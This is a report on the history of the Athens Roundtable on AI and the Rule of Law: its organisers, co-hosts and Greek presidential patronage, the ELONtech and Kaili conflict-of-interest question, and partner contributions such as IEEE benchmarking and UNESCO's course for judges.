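# Co-hosts, partners and patrons of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law

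## The seven editions, the titles partners held, and the Greek presidency as patron

The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law is an international conference about how courts, legislatures and regulators should deal with artificial intelligence. It first met in September 2019 and had held seven editions by December 2025, only the first of them in Greece. The Future Society, a nonprofit registered in the United States and Europe, has run every edition, each time with a different group of partners drawn from intergovernmental organisations, universities, law firms, foundations and technology companies. A Greek public office has been its patron throughout.

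The Future Society (TFS) is a convenor that also develops and argues for rules on AI, from statutes to corporate policies. According to *The Future Society*, its profile on the nonprofit listings site Idealist, TFS has advised decision-makers since 2014 and aims to align AI "through better governance". Any claim about a partner's influence has to allow for the possibility that TFS, which has positions of its own, chose a topic for reasons unrelated to its partners.

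The Future Society's *About The Athens Roundtable*, the programme for the 2022 edition, gives the conference three aims: to close the gap between AI policy and practice, to teach judges, lawyers and policymakers about AI's risks, and to build a body of evidence, including shared benchmarks, for judging AI systems. It also names a four-member steering committee, on which neither the patron nor any co-host had a seat. Three members came from TFS, and the fourth, Mantalena Kaili, directed ELONtech, the European Law Observatory on New Technologies, which co-founded the Roundtable and co-organised it up to 2022.

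### The editions from 2019 to 2025

The first edition was a working weekend at a resort in Lagonissi, near Athens. Its programme, the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2019), scheduled three breakout groups to meet for an hour and a half, followed by 75 minutes for each group to report and take questions. The next two editions were online and drew a larger audience. The Future Society (TFS) counted more than 3,600 participants from 120 countries over the first three years. The 2022 edition lasted two days, the first in the European Parliament in Brussels with an online audience and the second wholly online. The next three editions were held in Washington, Paris and London. TFS's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) reports that 140 people attended public panels in the morning and two closed-door dialogues in the afternoon in London. That figure excludes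 the livestream audience, so it does not show that the Roundtable shrank.

The Future Society (TFS), the organiser, did not always publish the fullest list of partners. The 2020 list below comes from *JFI co-hosts international roundtable on AI governance with UNESCO, Future Society*, by the Jain Family Institute, a research organisation that took part. The 2021 list comes from the Council of Europe's *Athens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and Rule of Law* (2021), and the 2023 list from TFS's own press release, *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023). The Greek technology outlet Infocom reported the 2024 partners, and an advance notice on the OECD's AI policy site, *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025), gives those for 2025. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, appears in every list from 2020 on. The OECD,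 an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, appears from 2022.

| Edition | Date and place | Organiser | Patron | Co-hosts (from 2024, "partners") | Supporters and other backers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20–22 September 2019, Lagonissi | TFS, ELONtech | President Prokopios Pavlopoulos | None listed under that title | Debevoise & Plimpton (law firm) and Microsoft, as dinner hosts | Council of Europe; The Future Society |
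| Second | 16–17 November 2020, online | TFS, ELONtech | President Katerina Sakellaropoulou | UNESCO; STOA (the European Parliament's science and technology panel); National Judicial College; Jain Family Institute; others | | Jain Family Institute |
| Third | 6–7 December 2021, online | TFS, ELONtech | President Sakellaropoulou | UNESCO; Council of Europe; STOA; IEEE SA (an engineering standards body); Center on Civil Justice at New York University; National Judicial College; others | | Council of Europe |
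| Fourth | 1–2 December 2022, Brussels and online | TFS, ELONtech | President Sakellaropoulou | European Parliament; UNESCO; OECD; Council of Europe; IEEE; Cravath (law firm); Amazon Web Services | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, as partner; Jain Family Institute, Arnold & Porter (law firm) and Debevoise & Plimpton, as supporters | The Future Society |
| Fifth | 30 November–1 December 2023, Washington | TFS | Embassy of Greece in Washington | Two George Washington University institutes (IISTP and TRAILS); UNESCO; OECD; World Bank; IEEE; Homo Digitalis; Center for AI and Digital Policy; Paul, Weiss (law firm); Arnold & Porter; Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | | The Future Society |
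| Sixth | December 2024, OECD headquarters, Paris | TFS | President Sakellaropoulou | OECD; UNESCO; France's AI summit; AI & Society Institute; CNNum (France's digital council); Make.org; a technology hub at Sciences Po | Greece's delegation to the OECD | Infocom |
| Seventh | 4 December 2025, Royal United Services Institute, London | TFS | President Constantine Tassoulas | OECD; UNESCO | Cooperative AI Foundation, as host of the speakers' reception | *Facing the stakes of AI together* |

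No eighth edition seems to have been announced by early December 2026, and TFS's account of the London meeting, published in February, gave no date or place for one. Every edition since 2020 has fallen in November or December, so a 2026 meeting now looks unlikely. One is still possible, since TFS issued its 2023 press release only seventeen days before that year's meeting began.

### What the titles mean

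The 2022 programme is the clearest guide to the titles because it distinguishes four roles. An organiser runs an edition, sets its programme and issues the invitations. A patron is a public office that lends its name. Co-hosts are institutions the organiser lists as jointly presenting the edition. Supporters rank below co-hosts and provide some kind of support, which the programme does not specify.

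A co-host often provides the venue, as the European Parliament did in 2022, but it does not have to. Homo Digitalis (2023), a Greek digital-rights group, announced itself as one of the co-hosts of an edition held in a Washington auditorium. Two years later, the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, provided the venue for the seventh edition, but the organiser's notice gives it no title.

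Other organisations used the titles more loosely than the organiser did. The Elliott School of International Affairs' *IISTP Co-Hosts the Fifth Edition of the Athens Roundtable* (2023), the university's account of the Washington meeting, lists the Greek embassy, the World Bank and two law firms as "co-sponsors", although TFS had listed the embassy separately. The Jain Family Institute counted TFS and ELONtech among the co-hosts in 2020, when they were the organisers. Partners' titles also changed from year to year. The Jain Family Institute went from co-host in 2020 to supporter in 2022, and Arnold & Porter went from supporter in 2022 to co-host in 2023, but none of the notices explains either change. From 2024, "in cooperation with" and "in partnership with" largely replace "co-host". The 2025 notice describes an edition "hosted in partnership with" the OECD and UNESCO, so it seems fair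 to treat these later partners as co-hosts. The titles are not a reliable guide to how much each partner contributed.

Two cases do not fit the definitions neatly. Debevoise & Plimpton hosted the welcome reception and dinner on the Friday evening before the 2019 sessions, but the programme does not present the firm as a joint presenter of the Roundtable or attach its name to any working session. The same is true of Microsoft, although the programme describes the Saturday dinner as "co-hosted by The Future Society and Microsoft". Because both companies hosted meals rather than the Roundtable itself, they belong with the supporters for 2019. In 2022, TFS gave Debevoise the title of supporter.

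TFS reported that the seventh edition, in London, opened with a reception at the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) shows that the foundation, which works on the risks and benefits of AI agents interacting with one another, hosted this reception for the speakers on the evening before the conference. The House of Lords was the venue, not a partner, although one of its members, Lord Clement-Jones, spoke at the Roundtable. The foundation hosted only the reception and was not a co-host of the edition.

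### The presidency's name

Three presidents of Greece have been patrons of the Roundtable: Pavlopoulos in 2019, Sakellaropoulou from 2020 to 2022 and again in 2024, and Tassoulas, who took office in March 2025, for the London edition. The patronage continued through two changes of president, which suggests a lasting tie with the office, or at least a request that the office routinely grants, more than one president's personal interest. English texts use "auspices", "patronage" and "aegis". Infocom's Greek report uses the stock phrase *ypó tin aigída*, "under the aegis", and nothing suggests that the English terms refer to different commitments.

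Pavlopoulos is the only president listed as a speaker in a programme. The 2019 schedule gives him half an hour on the Saturday morning, straight after the welcome, and names no other speaker. The 2022 programme lists Sakellaropoulou as patron but not in any session, though one keynote on the first day still had no speaker when TFS issued the programme.

The 2023 edition broke the run of presidential patronage. TFS announced that the Washington meeting would take place under the aegis of the Greek embassy there, and mentioned the presidency only in recounting how the Roundtable began. It gave no reason for the change. The most likely explanation is convenience, since an embassy is the obvious Greek office to ask in a foreign capital, but Paris and London also have Greek embassies and the presidency was patron in both. The change also matters constitutionally, because an embassy answers to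 the foreign ministry and so to the government of the day, which the president does not lead.

A Greek president has fairly little power, which limits how much weight the president's patronage carries. Parliament elects the president for five years, and the role has been mainly ceremonial since a constitutional reform in 1986. The Presidency of the Hellenic Republic's *Powers of the President* explains that under article 30 of the Constitution the president "regulates the functions of the institutions of the Republic", but has limited powers compared with the prime minister and the ministers. Under article 50, the president has only the powers that the Constitution, and laws consistent with it, explicitly confer.

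An invited minister or judge can take patronage from the Greek presidency as a sign that the head of state considers the event respectable. Patronage probably helps attract speakers, though no document measures that. It cannot commit the Greek government to a position on AI, because the president does not make government policy, and it is not evidence that the presidency funded the event or helped set its agenda.

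A president's patronage need not include material support. The Czech presidency is also largely ceremonial, and its office's *Information for Applicants* warns organisers that patronage brings no personal participation by the president, no help in organising the event and no financial support, and that they should regard it as an honour. Those rules bind only the Czech office, and the half-hour set aside for Pavlopoulos suggests that Greek practice is less strict about personal participation.

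The Greek presidency's patronage is a mark of esteem that at least one other organiser of conferences on AI and law, the European Public Law Organization, has also received. Pavlopoulos gave his auspices to its one-day meeting in Athens in February 2020, the *Conference about the challenges of Artificial Intelligence in Law, Economy and Society* (2020). Tassoulas did the same in June 2026 for the fourth conference in that series, according to the organisation's *High-Level Conference on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

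### What the Greek government added

Ministers and diplomats took part in the Roundtable as well as lending it their names. In 2022 three Greek officials were on the programme, all on the second day. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the minister for digital governance, was the first of five speakers in a 25-minute opening. Christos Dimas, the deputy minister responsible for research and technology, and Yannis Mastrogeorgiou, the government's special secretary for strategic foresight, shared the day's last ten minutes with ELONtech's director. (Mastrogeorgiou's office was in the "Presidency of the Government", the prime minister's apparatus, which is separate from the presidency of the Republic.) These were courtesy slots. None of the three sat on a panel, where the arguments about the EU's AI Act and about enforcement were to take place.

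Greece played a more substantial part in the 2024 edition. Infocom reported that the Paris meeting took place with the help of Greece's permanent delegation to the OECD and its head, Ambassador George Pagoulatos, but did not specify how they helped. The meeting was held at the OECD's headquarters, so a delegation accredited there could have been of practical use, but that is a guess. Infocom also described the Roundtable as another chance for Greece to be seen internationally, after it chaired an OECD strategy meeting on the future of AI governance that October.

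In his speech, Dimitris Papastergiou, by then the digital governance minister, called the concentration of data and algorithms in very few hands the elephant in the room. He argued that other languages are under threat because 90 per cent of data is in English, and he wanted Europe to build its own open-source language model that depends on no outside supplier. He also asked the large platforms to stop feeding minors unsuitable or addictive material, and listed Greek projects under way, including a national AI strategy and the Daedalus supercomputer.

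The advance notice for 2025 lists Sofia Zacharaki, the education minister, as a speaker. TFS's account of the event does not mention her, but its list of speakers ends with "among others", so it is unclear whether she spoke.

### Three grades of evidence

A partner or patron can contribute by lending its name, sending a minister or helping with arrangements without changing what the Roundtable discusses. The evidence on whether any of these contributions did change the discussion falls into three levels of strength.

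The strongest evidence of a partner's role is a document that ties a session to the partner's own work, as the 2019 programme does. It gave half an hour each to CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, and IEEE, the engineers' institute, to present the background and objectives of their principles for AI. The next quarter of an hour covered what the two sets had in common, and breakout groups then discussed how to put such principles into practice.

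Cases where a partner's staff spoke or moderated get a middle grade. For instance, Peter Schildkraut of Arnold & Porter was scheduled to moderate the 2022 panel on regulatory compliance. A moderator can steer a conversation and a speaker can raise a favourite theme, but the organiser may have chosen the subject before looking for someone to discuss it. The Greek ministers also get this grade, as does Pavlopoulos for 2019.

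The weakest grade is a bare listing, which means the partner's name was on the programme in a year when its subject was discussed. Sakellaropoulou's patronage in 2022 supports only this grade.

The grades are based on written records, which don't capture all influence. TFS attributes the 2025 agenda to several months of "policy research, advocacy, and coalition-building", and a partner could have won or lost an argument during those months without any programme recording it. A low grade therefore means that influence is unproven, and the partner may still have had some.

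The grades are easy to confuse, as children's safety shows. Papastergiou raised the subject in Paris in 2024. A year later the London agenda had a session on children and frontier AI, and the Greek education minister, Zacharaki, was among the announced speakers. No document links the session to the Greek government, and the London speakers also included the director of 5Rights, a children's rights organisation with good reason to want the same session. The case for Greek influence on the agenda would rise to the middle grade if Zacharaki did speak, but Papastergiou's remarks the year before add very little to it.

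## ELONtech and the European Parliament

ELONtech and the European Parliament had more standing in the Roundtable than any Greek minister. ELONtech co-organised the first four editions, and the Parliament co-hosted three of them, at first through its science and technology panel, STOA. Their histories are connected because ELONtech's director, Mantalena Kaili, is the sister of Eva Kaili, the Greek politician who spoke for the Parliament at the 2020 and 2022 meetings.

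### Who founded the Roundtable

The organisers never defined "co-founder", and the published lists of founders differ. *Digital revolution and legal evolution* (Kritikos, 2021), STOA's account of the 2020 edition, names IEEE SA, The Future Society (TFS) and ELONtech. The Athens Roundtable's 2022 programme credits only TFS and ELONtech. In November 2023, TFS wrote that it had "co-founded" the conference but named no other founder.

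ELONtech has a good claim to the title because it was an organiser from the start and both of the earlier lists include it. Only Kritikos counts IEEE SA, the standards arm of IEEE. He may have done so because IEEE presented its AI principles at the 2019 meeting, but CEPEJ did the same and none of the three lists includes it. The 2023 wording is weak evidence about 2019, since TFS wrote it four years later, when ELONtech was no longer an organiser.

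Co-founding the Roundtable does not seem to have guaranteed a permanent role. By 2022 IEEE was only a co-host. ELONtech still had its seat on the steering committee, but it was also organising that year's edition, which is enough to explain the seat.

### What ELONtech was

In the 2022 programme, ELONtech described itself as an initiative of professionals and researchers in law and technology. It said it was interested in the tension between regulation and innovation, changes in how states make and enforce law, and "decentralized organizations", which typically run on shared software such as a blockchain instead of through ordinary management. According to *Qatargate*, a summary of a Politico investigation on the Greek business site ot.gr, Mantalena Kaili founded the communications organisation Made Group in Athens in 2017, and Made Group set up ELONtech in 2018. Kaili had studied law. Some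 reports spell her first name Madalena.

As an organiser, ELONtech had more formal say over the programme than any co-host, although TFS had a majority on the steering committee. It is hard to tell how ELONtech used its say, because the 2022 programme does not identify any session as ELONtech's, and Mantalena Kaili's only speaking slot was in the closing remarks.

The choice of subjects is mixed evidence of ELONtech's influence. ELONtech's entry in the EU's register of lobbyists, which Mantalena Kaili disputes, listed blockchain as its main focus, yet the 2022 programme has no session on blockchain or decentralised organisations. Much of the first day dealt with law enforcement in the age of AI, which is closer to another of ELONtech's interests, but TFS cared about enforcement too. ELONtech had a vote on the agenda and so probably influenced it, but no particular session can be traced to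 it.

### STOA and the 2020 edition

STOA is a panel of 27 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that commissions studies on scientific and technical questions. Eva Kaili, a social democrat, became its chair in 2017, and Kuljanic and Millar (2019) reported that she would continue after the panel's election that October. Schaefer's February 2023 newsletter issue, *EU summit topics + China’s ETS + How Kaili used the EPRS*, presented research by the journalist Charlotte Wirth into Kaili's time on the panel. Wirth found that Kaili had made AI the panel's first priority, ahead of the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. The panel's loosely worded rules allowed this.

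A conference on AI and law therefore suited STOA under Kaili. Kritikos linked the panel's decision to co-host the 2020 edition with its recent launch of a Centre for Artificial Intelligence. The online meeting drew more than 700 people.

Kaili gave the opening and closing remarks. She wanted Europe to lead on AI with a legal framework modelled on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and she called for agreed ways to measure whether an AI system is ethical. In her view, the rule of law must mean stopping governments and large companies from using AI to access citizens' sensitive data or manipulate what people perceive. She also argued that developers should build privacy and ethics into a system from the first design to its use, above all in legal settings.

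Much of the discussion concerned algorithms that decide cases or help judges and officials decide them. According to Kritikos's summary, the speakers thought "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can inspect, were unacceptable when the data might be biased and no one was clearly accountable for the result. Bias came up in almost every panel. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, recommended that the EU work closely with UNESCO to make its ethical principles more specific. Several regulators complained that their usual methods were too slow for AI and wanted newer tools, such as assessments of a system's ethical impact. Speakers also called for rules on AI weapons and an international agreement on "red lines" in critical fields, an idea that governments and campaigners were still debating years later.

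Kritikos, who was writing for a co-host, reported a good deal of consensus and no disagreements, which is surprising for a two-day meeting of regulators, companies and campaigners. Wirth reported that Kritikos had worked in STOA's secretariat and moved to Kaili's office in 2022. Kritikos's account is good evidence of what STOA wanted from the Roundtable and what its chair argued, but it is less reliable on how much everyone else agreed.

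STOA's role in 2020 falls in the middle grade of evidence because Kaili gave two speeches. She could set the tone at the start and end of the meeting, but Kritikos did not report that STOA chose any of the subjects discussed in between. The Council of Europe listed STOA as a co-host again in 2021 but did not explain what the panel contributed.

### The Brussels sessions on EU law

The Parliament was more directly involved in 2022, when it co-hosted in its own name and the first day, 1 December, took place in its building. Eva Kaili became one of the Parliament's vice-presidents that January and gave up the chair of STOA in March. But IAPP's *Eva Kaili*, a profile from a professional association for privacy specialists, lists STOA among her duties as vice-president.

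She and Nicolas Miailhe, the president of TFS, were due to open the meeting together. The programme then turned to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which was still a draft. The speakers on a 55-minute panel, "The Path Towards an Enforceable EU AI Act", were Kaili, her fellow MEP Eva Maydell, a European Commission adviser, two Slovak officials and a former American judge who was now a partner at Cravath. Nicolas Moes, who directed TFS's work on EU AI governance, moderated.

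The organisers asked the panel what amendments and compromises had emerged, how the draft's prohibitions compared with those in other international frameworks, and how to enforce the Act so that it made a recognisable difference to the people it was meant to protect. Enforcement was also the subject of the next session, a twenty-minute conversation between Paul Nemitz of the Commission's justice department and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter of the US Federal Trade Commission. The session took its title from a manifesto on enforcing law in the age of AI that the Roundtable's working groups had helped to produce.

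Another 55-minute panel, "Future-Proofing AI Governance", dealt with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks, including ones their developers did not plan for. A law that regulates AI by its use is hard to apply to such systems, because the developer may not know how they will be used. The panel was to discuss how the AI Act and other laws should treat them, and how to divide responsibility between the companies that develop a system and those that use it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the day before, and it soon made this a much more public problem.

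The speakers on that panel were Lucilla Sioli, who ran the Commission's work on AI and digital industry; Marek Havrda, a Czech deputy minister; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Sasha Rubel of Amazon Web Services, one of the co-hosts. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, moderated the panel, which included no MEPs.

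The evidence for the Parliament's influence is much stronger for the panel on enforcement than for the one on general-purpose AI. The enforcement panel gets the strongest grade because the programme links it to a bill that the Parliament was amending, and two members of the Parliament were on the panel. But the AI Act was the obvious subject for a conference on AI and law in Brussels, and TFS had its own staff working on it, so the Parliament may only have made that choice easier by supplying a room and people who knew the bill. The general-purpose AI panel gets the weakest grade because the only evidence is the Parliament's name on the programme.

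### The Kaili sisters and the conflict-of-interest question

Belgian police arrested Eva Kaili on 9 December 2022, eight days after the Brussels session. They were investigating whether Qatar and Morocco had paid for influence in the European Parliament. She denies the charges against her, and Qatar denies wrongdoing. None of the reports described here accuses the Roundtable or TFS of anything, and none reports a charge against Mantalena Kaili.

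The arrest led journalists to examine how Eva Kaili's parliamentary work overlapped with her sister's organisations. The overlap raises a conflict-of-interest question about the partnership, separate from the criminal case. A conflict of interest exists when a private tie could affect an official decision, whether or not it does. In 2020 STOA, which Eva Kaili chaired, co-hosted an event that her sister was helping to organise. Two years later Eva Kaili, by then a vice-president of the Parliament, hosted the same event there. The 2022 programme lists both women's names and posts but not that they are related.

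Politico found overlap beyond the Roundtable. According to ot.gr's summary of its report, Eva Kaili was an adviser to ELONtech, and the Parliament's list of her aides included one of ELONtech's editors and, as a service provider, its senior legal adviser. Mantalena Kaili told Politico that she had worked for her sister as an assistant based in Athens, under a contract she said the rules allowed. Her name was never on the Parliament's list, and she said she did not know why.

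ELONtech also had a seat on the international advisory board that Eva Kaili set up for STOA, as did the Qatar Foundation, a state-linked body for education and science. The board was unpaid, but according to Schaefer's newsletter, it had privileged insight into EU legislation, could make its own proposals, and discussed proposed AI laws at a meeting in June 2021. ELONtech was helping to run a conference on AI law while it had a seat on a board that advised MEPs about AI.

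The Parliament replied that the STOA panel had accepted the board's membership, which answers the charge that Kaili appointed it without approval. The reply does not establish whether the other members knew who ran ELONtech. Wirth wrote that nobody in the Parliament seemed to have noticed the potential conflicts.

Mantalena Kaili questioned how far her work overlapped with her sister's, and said that some of Made Group's activities did not follow Eva's agenda. She also said that ELONtech was neither a legal entity nor an NGO and "has not received a single euro of funding". The EU grants that Politico described are consistent with this, because they went to Made Group for projects unconnected with the Roundtable. If ELONtech was not a legal entity, it probably could not have signed contracts or held sponsors' money for the conference, so TFS or someone else would have had to do so. Her denial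 of funding does not rule out a conflict of interest, because a family tie can create one even if no money is involved.

ELONtech's status as a lobbying organisation is also disputed. In late December 2022, Mantalena Kaili asked LobbyFacts, a website that republishes data from the EU's register, to delete its entry on ELONtech. According to ot.gr's *Eva Kaili’s sister Madalena is trying to delete her company*, which summarises a later Politico report, she wrote that the entry was false, and LobbyFacts answered that organisations supply the register's data themselves. Her lawyer said that neither he nor she knew how ELONtech got onto the register. The register's staff had not replied when Politico published.

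Politico also reported, citing an unnamed person in an MEP's office, that STOA was reviewing the advisory board and other events and initiatives from Eva Kaili's tenure to check that everything had been done transparently. It is unclear how the review ended or whether it covered the Roundtable. The Brussels meeting took place after Kaili left the chair, so a review limited to her tenure might have excluded it.

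The Belgian criminal case was still open in late 2026 and does not seem to have reached trial. In February the Brussels Court of Appeal rejected most of the defendants' objections to the investigation and allowed it to continue, but left some points for the judge at any trial, according to the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026). The inquiry was still widening in September, when Greece's parliament lifted the immunity of a former European commissioner who denies any link to the case, according to Reuters' *Greek parliament lifts immunity of ex-Commissioner amid 'Qatargate' probe* (2026). In October Eva Kaili told a conference that a court in Milan had examined the same evidence and shelved the case. Newpost's *Εύα Καϊλή* (2026) quotes her as saying that the affair increasingly looked like a judicial scandal.

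### The 2023 list

The Future Society did not include ELONtech or the Parliament among the organisers and co-hosts it announced for Washington in November 2023, and gave no reason for either absence. In an email of 14 December 2022 that Politico obtained, ELONtech had told its unpaid advisers that it was "obliged to curtail its operations" because of "unforeseen and turbulent conditions". The passages Politico quoted do not mention the Roundtable.

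Like the Parliament, the Council of Europe, Cravath and Amazon Web Services were co-hosts in Brussels but not in Washington. MEPs remained involved in the Roundtable. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act with Dragoș Tudorache, recorded closing remarks for the 2022 meeting, and TFS announced Tudorache as a speaker for 2023.

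## IEEE, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD

The European Parliament brought a bill to the Roundtable, while IEEE, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD brought AI instruments, which are texts or tools intended to guide how others build, use or regulate AI. The Roundtable discussed the four organizations' work from its first edition to its seventh.

### The principles sessions of 2019

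Participants in the first edition spent much of Saturday morning on AI principles. According to the programme published by the Council of Europe, this part of the day began with 45 minutes on the general principles of the European Union, the OECD and IEEE. CEPEJ and IEEE then presented their principles for courts and legal practice. CEPEJ had adopted an ethical charter for AI in judicial systems the previous December, and IEEE had covered law in *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guide to the ethics of autonomous systems.

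One of the afternoon's three breakout groups covered evidence that people were applying such principles in practice, and the scope for certificates and standards. Another covered the policy foundations, and the third covered the education of everyone involved. These groups correspond closely to the three goals in the Athens Roundtable's 2022 programme. Between the two events, Nicolas Miailhe of TFS used much the same division in a session that UNESCO organised at a United Nations conference on internet policy. The Internet Governance Forum published the transcript as *AI and the Rule of Law in the Digital Ecosystem* (2021).

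| Breakout group, 2019 | Miailhe's term, 2021 | Goal, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, certification and standards | Standards | "Stronger Evidence", including shared benchmarks |
| Policy foundations | Policies | "Better Policies" |
| Stakeholder education | Competence | "Greater Capacities", including training for judges |

The basic plan of the Roundtable was therefore in place before UNESCO or the OECD became a partner, and both later fitted their work into it. There is a stronger case that CEPEJ and IEEE shaped the plan, but the groups were on the programme before anyone arrived in Lagonissi, so they cannot have come out of the presentations. If IEEE's standards arm was a co-founder, as Kritikos wrote, it may have helped to draw up the groups. Otherwise the case that both bodies had influence in 2019 rests on the principles sessions, which get the strongest grade.

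### IEEE and the problem of measurement

The organisers list IEEE or its standards arm as a co-host in 2021, 2022 and 2023, but not in 2024 or 2025. It contributed mainly to the question of how to tell whether a legal AI tool works, which was discussed from the start. Bloomberg Law's *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable* (2019) reported that the 80 or more participants in Greece debated how to make sure that AI performs as intended and that its operators are competent.

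Electronic discovery was the usual example. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant documents, and lawyers use AI to find them among what can be millions of files. As the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) explained, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began testing such tools in 2006 with two statistics:

- recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents
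- precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents the tool selected

Suppose a company holds 1,000 relevant documents and its tool selects 800 documents, of which 600 are relevant. Precision is 75 per cent, but recall is only 60 per cent, so the other side never sees 400 documents it should have received. A seller who quotes only the precision makes the tool look better than it is.

*Ethically Aligned Design* gave recall and precision as examples of meaningful measures. According to the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, it also called for proper sampling and statistics, and for test data that people had checked for bias and that resembled the data the tool would be used on. The people relying on the results also had to know about the methods and agree that they were sound.

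In the Internet Governance Forum session, Miailhe gave a political reason for wanting such tests: in a lawsuit between a large corporation and a small firm, the corporation could use its command of discovery technology as a weapon. He argued that open benchmarking protocols would help a judge broker fair terms between them. He also complained that companies were making claims about their products that nobody had objectively substantiated.

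Kritikos wrote that the 2020 meeting discussed the most mature AI standards and certification schemes and examined them in real applications. Benchmarking was on the agenda again in 2021, and by 2022 the Athens Roundtable listed "an ongoing program for interoperable AI benchmarks" among the products of its working groups. People can use the results of interoperable benchmarks across different countries or systems. The programme did not name the benchmarks or their funders.

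That year's panel on measurement lasted 35 minutes. Its speakers were Elham Tabassi of NIST, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European standards bodies' joint committee on AI, and Gry Hasselbalch, an adviser on an EU project promoting "human-centric" AI abroad. Eileen Lach, a former general counsel of IEEE, moderated. The organisers asked the panel how to test whether a system is fit for purpose and what had held such tests back. Clara Neppel, who directed IEEE's European office, gave closing remarks on the first day, and Ariel Conn, also an IEEE official, moderated a panel on human rights that began with autonomous weapons.

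The evidence that IEEE shaped the 2022 agenda is moderate. A former IEEE officer ran the measurement panel, but its questions did not concern an IEEE standard, and TFS wanted benchmarks for its own reasons. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that IEEE and TFS had jointly published a model protocol for electronic discovery, made up of a draft agreement with commentary and a guide for practitioners. It was meant to help parties in a lawsuit establish whether a document-review tool can be trusted, which is very close to what the evidence group had discussed in 2019.

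### The Council of Europe and the panel on international agreements

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, took part in 2019 through CEPEJ and co-hosted the Roundtable in 2021 and 2022. By then it was promoting a different instrument, a proposed treaty on AI. It contributed mainly by providing senior speakers. The Council of Europe (2021) announced that its secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, would open that year's meeting, that Jan Kleijssen, its director for the information society, would join a panel on European and American regulation, and that another official would speak about human rights.

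In 2022 Kleijssen was on a 40-minute panel called "Operationalizing International Agreements on AI" with Karine Perset, who led the OECD's AI unit, and Marielza Oliveira of UNESCO. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, moderated. The agenda named the OECD's AI Principles, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the Council of Europe's committee on AI, which was negotiating the treaty. Governments adopt the first two without becoming legally bound, whereas a treaty binds the states that ratify it. The organisers wanted to know how to put such agreements into effect and how much that would differ between legal systems and cultures.

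This panel is strong evidence for all three bodies, since the programme ties it directly to their own texts. Their representatives also had three of the five places in the opening of that edition's second day, where one of the questions was again the role of international agreements.

The Council of Europe then disappeared from the lists. The Future Society's 2023 announcement mentions it only among organisations that had attended earlier editions, and the 2024 and 2025 lists omit it. Nobody has published a reason. Distance from its seat in Strasbourg might explain its absence from Washington, but hardly from Paris.

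### UNESCO's course for judges

UNESCO has been a co-host or partner of every edition since 2020, the longest unbroken involvement of any institution except TFS. The 2022 panel considered its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, among other texts. UNESCO's most substantial joint project with the Roundtable was an online course for judges.

Prateek Sibal, who led UNESCO's AI work in this area, told the Internet Governance Forum session that the idea came up at the 2020 Roundtable. UNESCO already had an audience for it, having trained about 23,000 judges, prosecutors and other justice system workers, whom it calls "judicial operators", on freedom of expression and the safety of journalists over the previous decade. IndiaAI, an Indian government site, cited a UNESCO survey of 1,265 judicial operators in 100 countries, of whom 85 per cent wanted to learn how AI systems work and how the law might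 use them.

UNESCO and TFS developed the course with support from IEEE's standards arm, the US National Judicial College and Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre on the information society, according to IAU's *Unesco MOOC Artificial Intelligence and The Rule of Law*. The Open Society Foundations and a UNESCO fund for free expression funded it. Bar and Bench's *UNESCO announces open registration for new online course on AI* gave the start date as 14 March 2022. The National Judicial College hosted the course for six weeks, after which people could take it at their own pace.

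The course had six modules, in seven languages, covering why AI matters to justice systems, how courts were adopting it, online courts, algorithmic bias, human rights, and the ethics and governance of AI. An expert led each module, with one to three guests. According to the course leaflet by UNESCO (2022), the course was about AI in the administration of justice and left out AI's effect on substantive law, the rules that decide who is liable for what. This was a significant omission. When Benes Aldana, president of the National Judicial College, explained to the Internet Governance Forum session why judges needed training, many of his examples were questions of liability, such as who is responsible when a self-driving car kills someone or an AI system misses a diagnosis.

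Isabela Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, described a case at the same session that did fall within the course's scope. Brazil's Supreme Court was testing VICTOR, a system that checks whether an appeal raises an issue of wide social importance, which the court requires before it will hear one. Staff had needed 44 minutes for this check, and VICTOR took about five seconds. But the parties did not know when the court had used VICTOR, so they could not challenge it. Ferrari also doubted that having a civil servant approve each suggestion was an adequate defence, because people tend to trust a machine's answer as scientific.

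Ferrari returned for a 15-minute conversation at the 2022 Roundtable with Sibal and Lilian Itemba, a judge of Tanzania's High Court. One of the organisers' three questions was what the speakers had learned from the course. This again puts UNESCO in the strongest grade. It supplied the means to train judges, including translation and a worldwide network of courts, which TFS could hardly have provided alone. However, education had been a theme since 2019, when UNESCO was not yet a co-host, so UNESCO does not seem to have put the training of judges on the agenda.

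The course eventually reached more than 5,900 judicial operators in 142 countries, according to *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*, a profile on the European Training Platform, an EU site for legal training. The profile does not separate those who finished from those who only enrolled. *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course on AI*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a successor that UNESCO developed with three parts of the university and paid for with EU support. The new course takes about 18 hours, according to eucrim's *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*, and draws on a toolkit that UNESCO wrote for judges. Neither account of the new course mentions TFS or the Roundtable.

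### The OECD and the closed sessions of 2025

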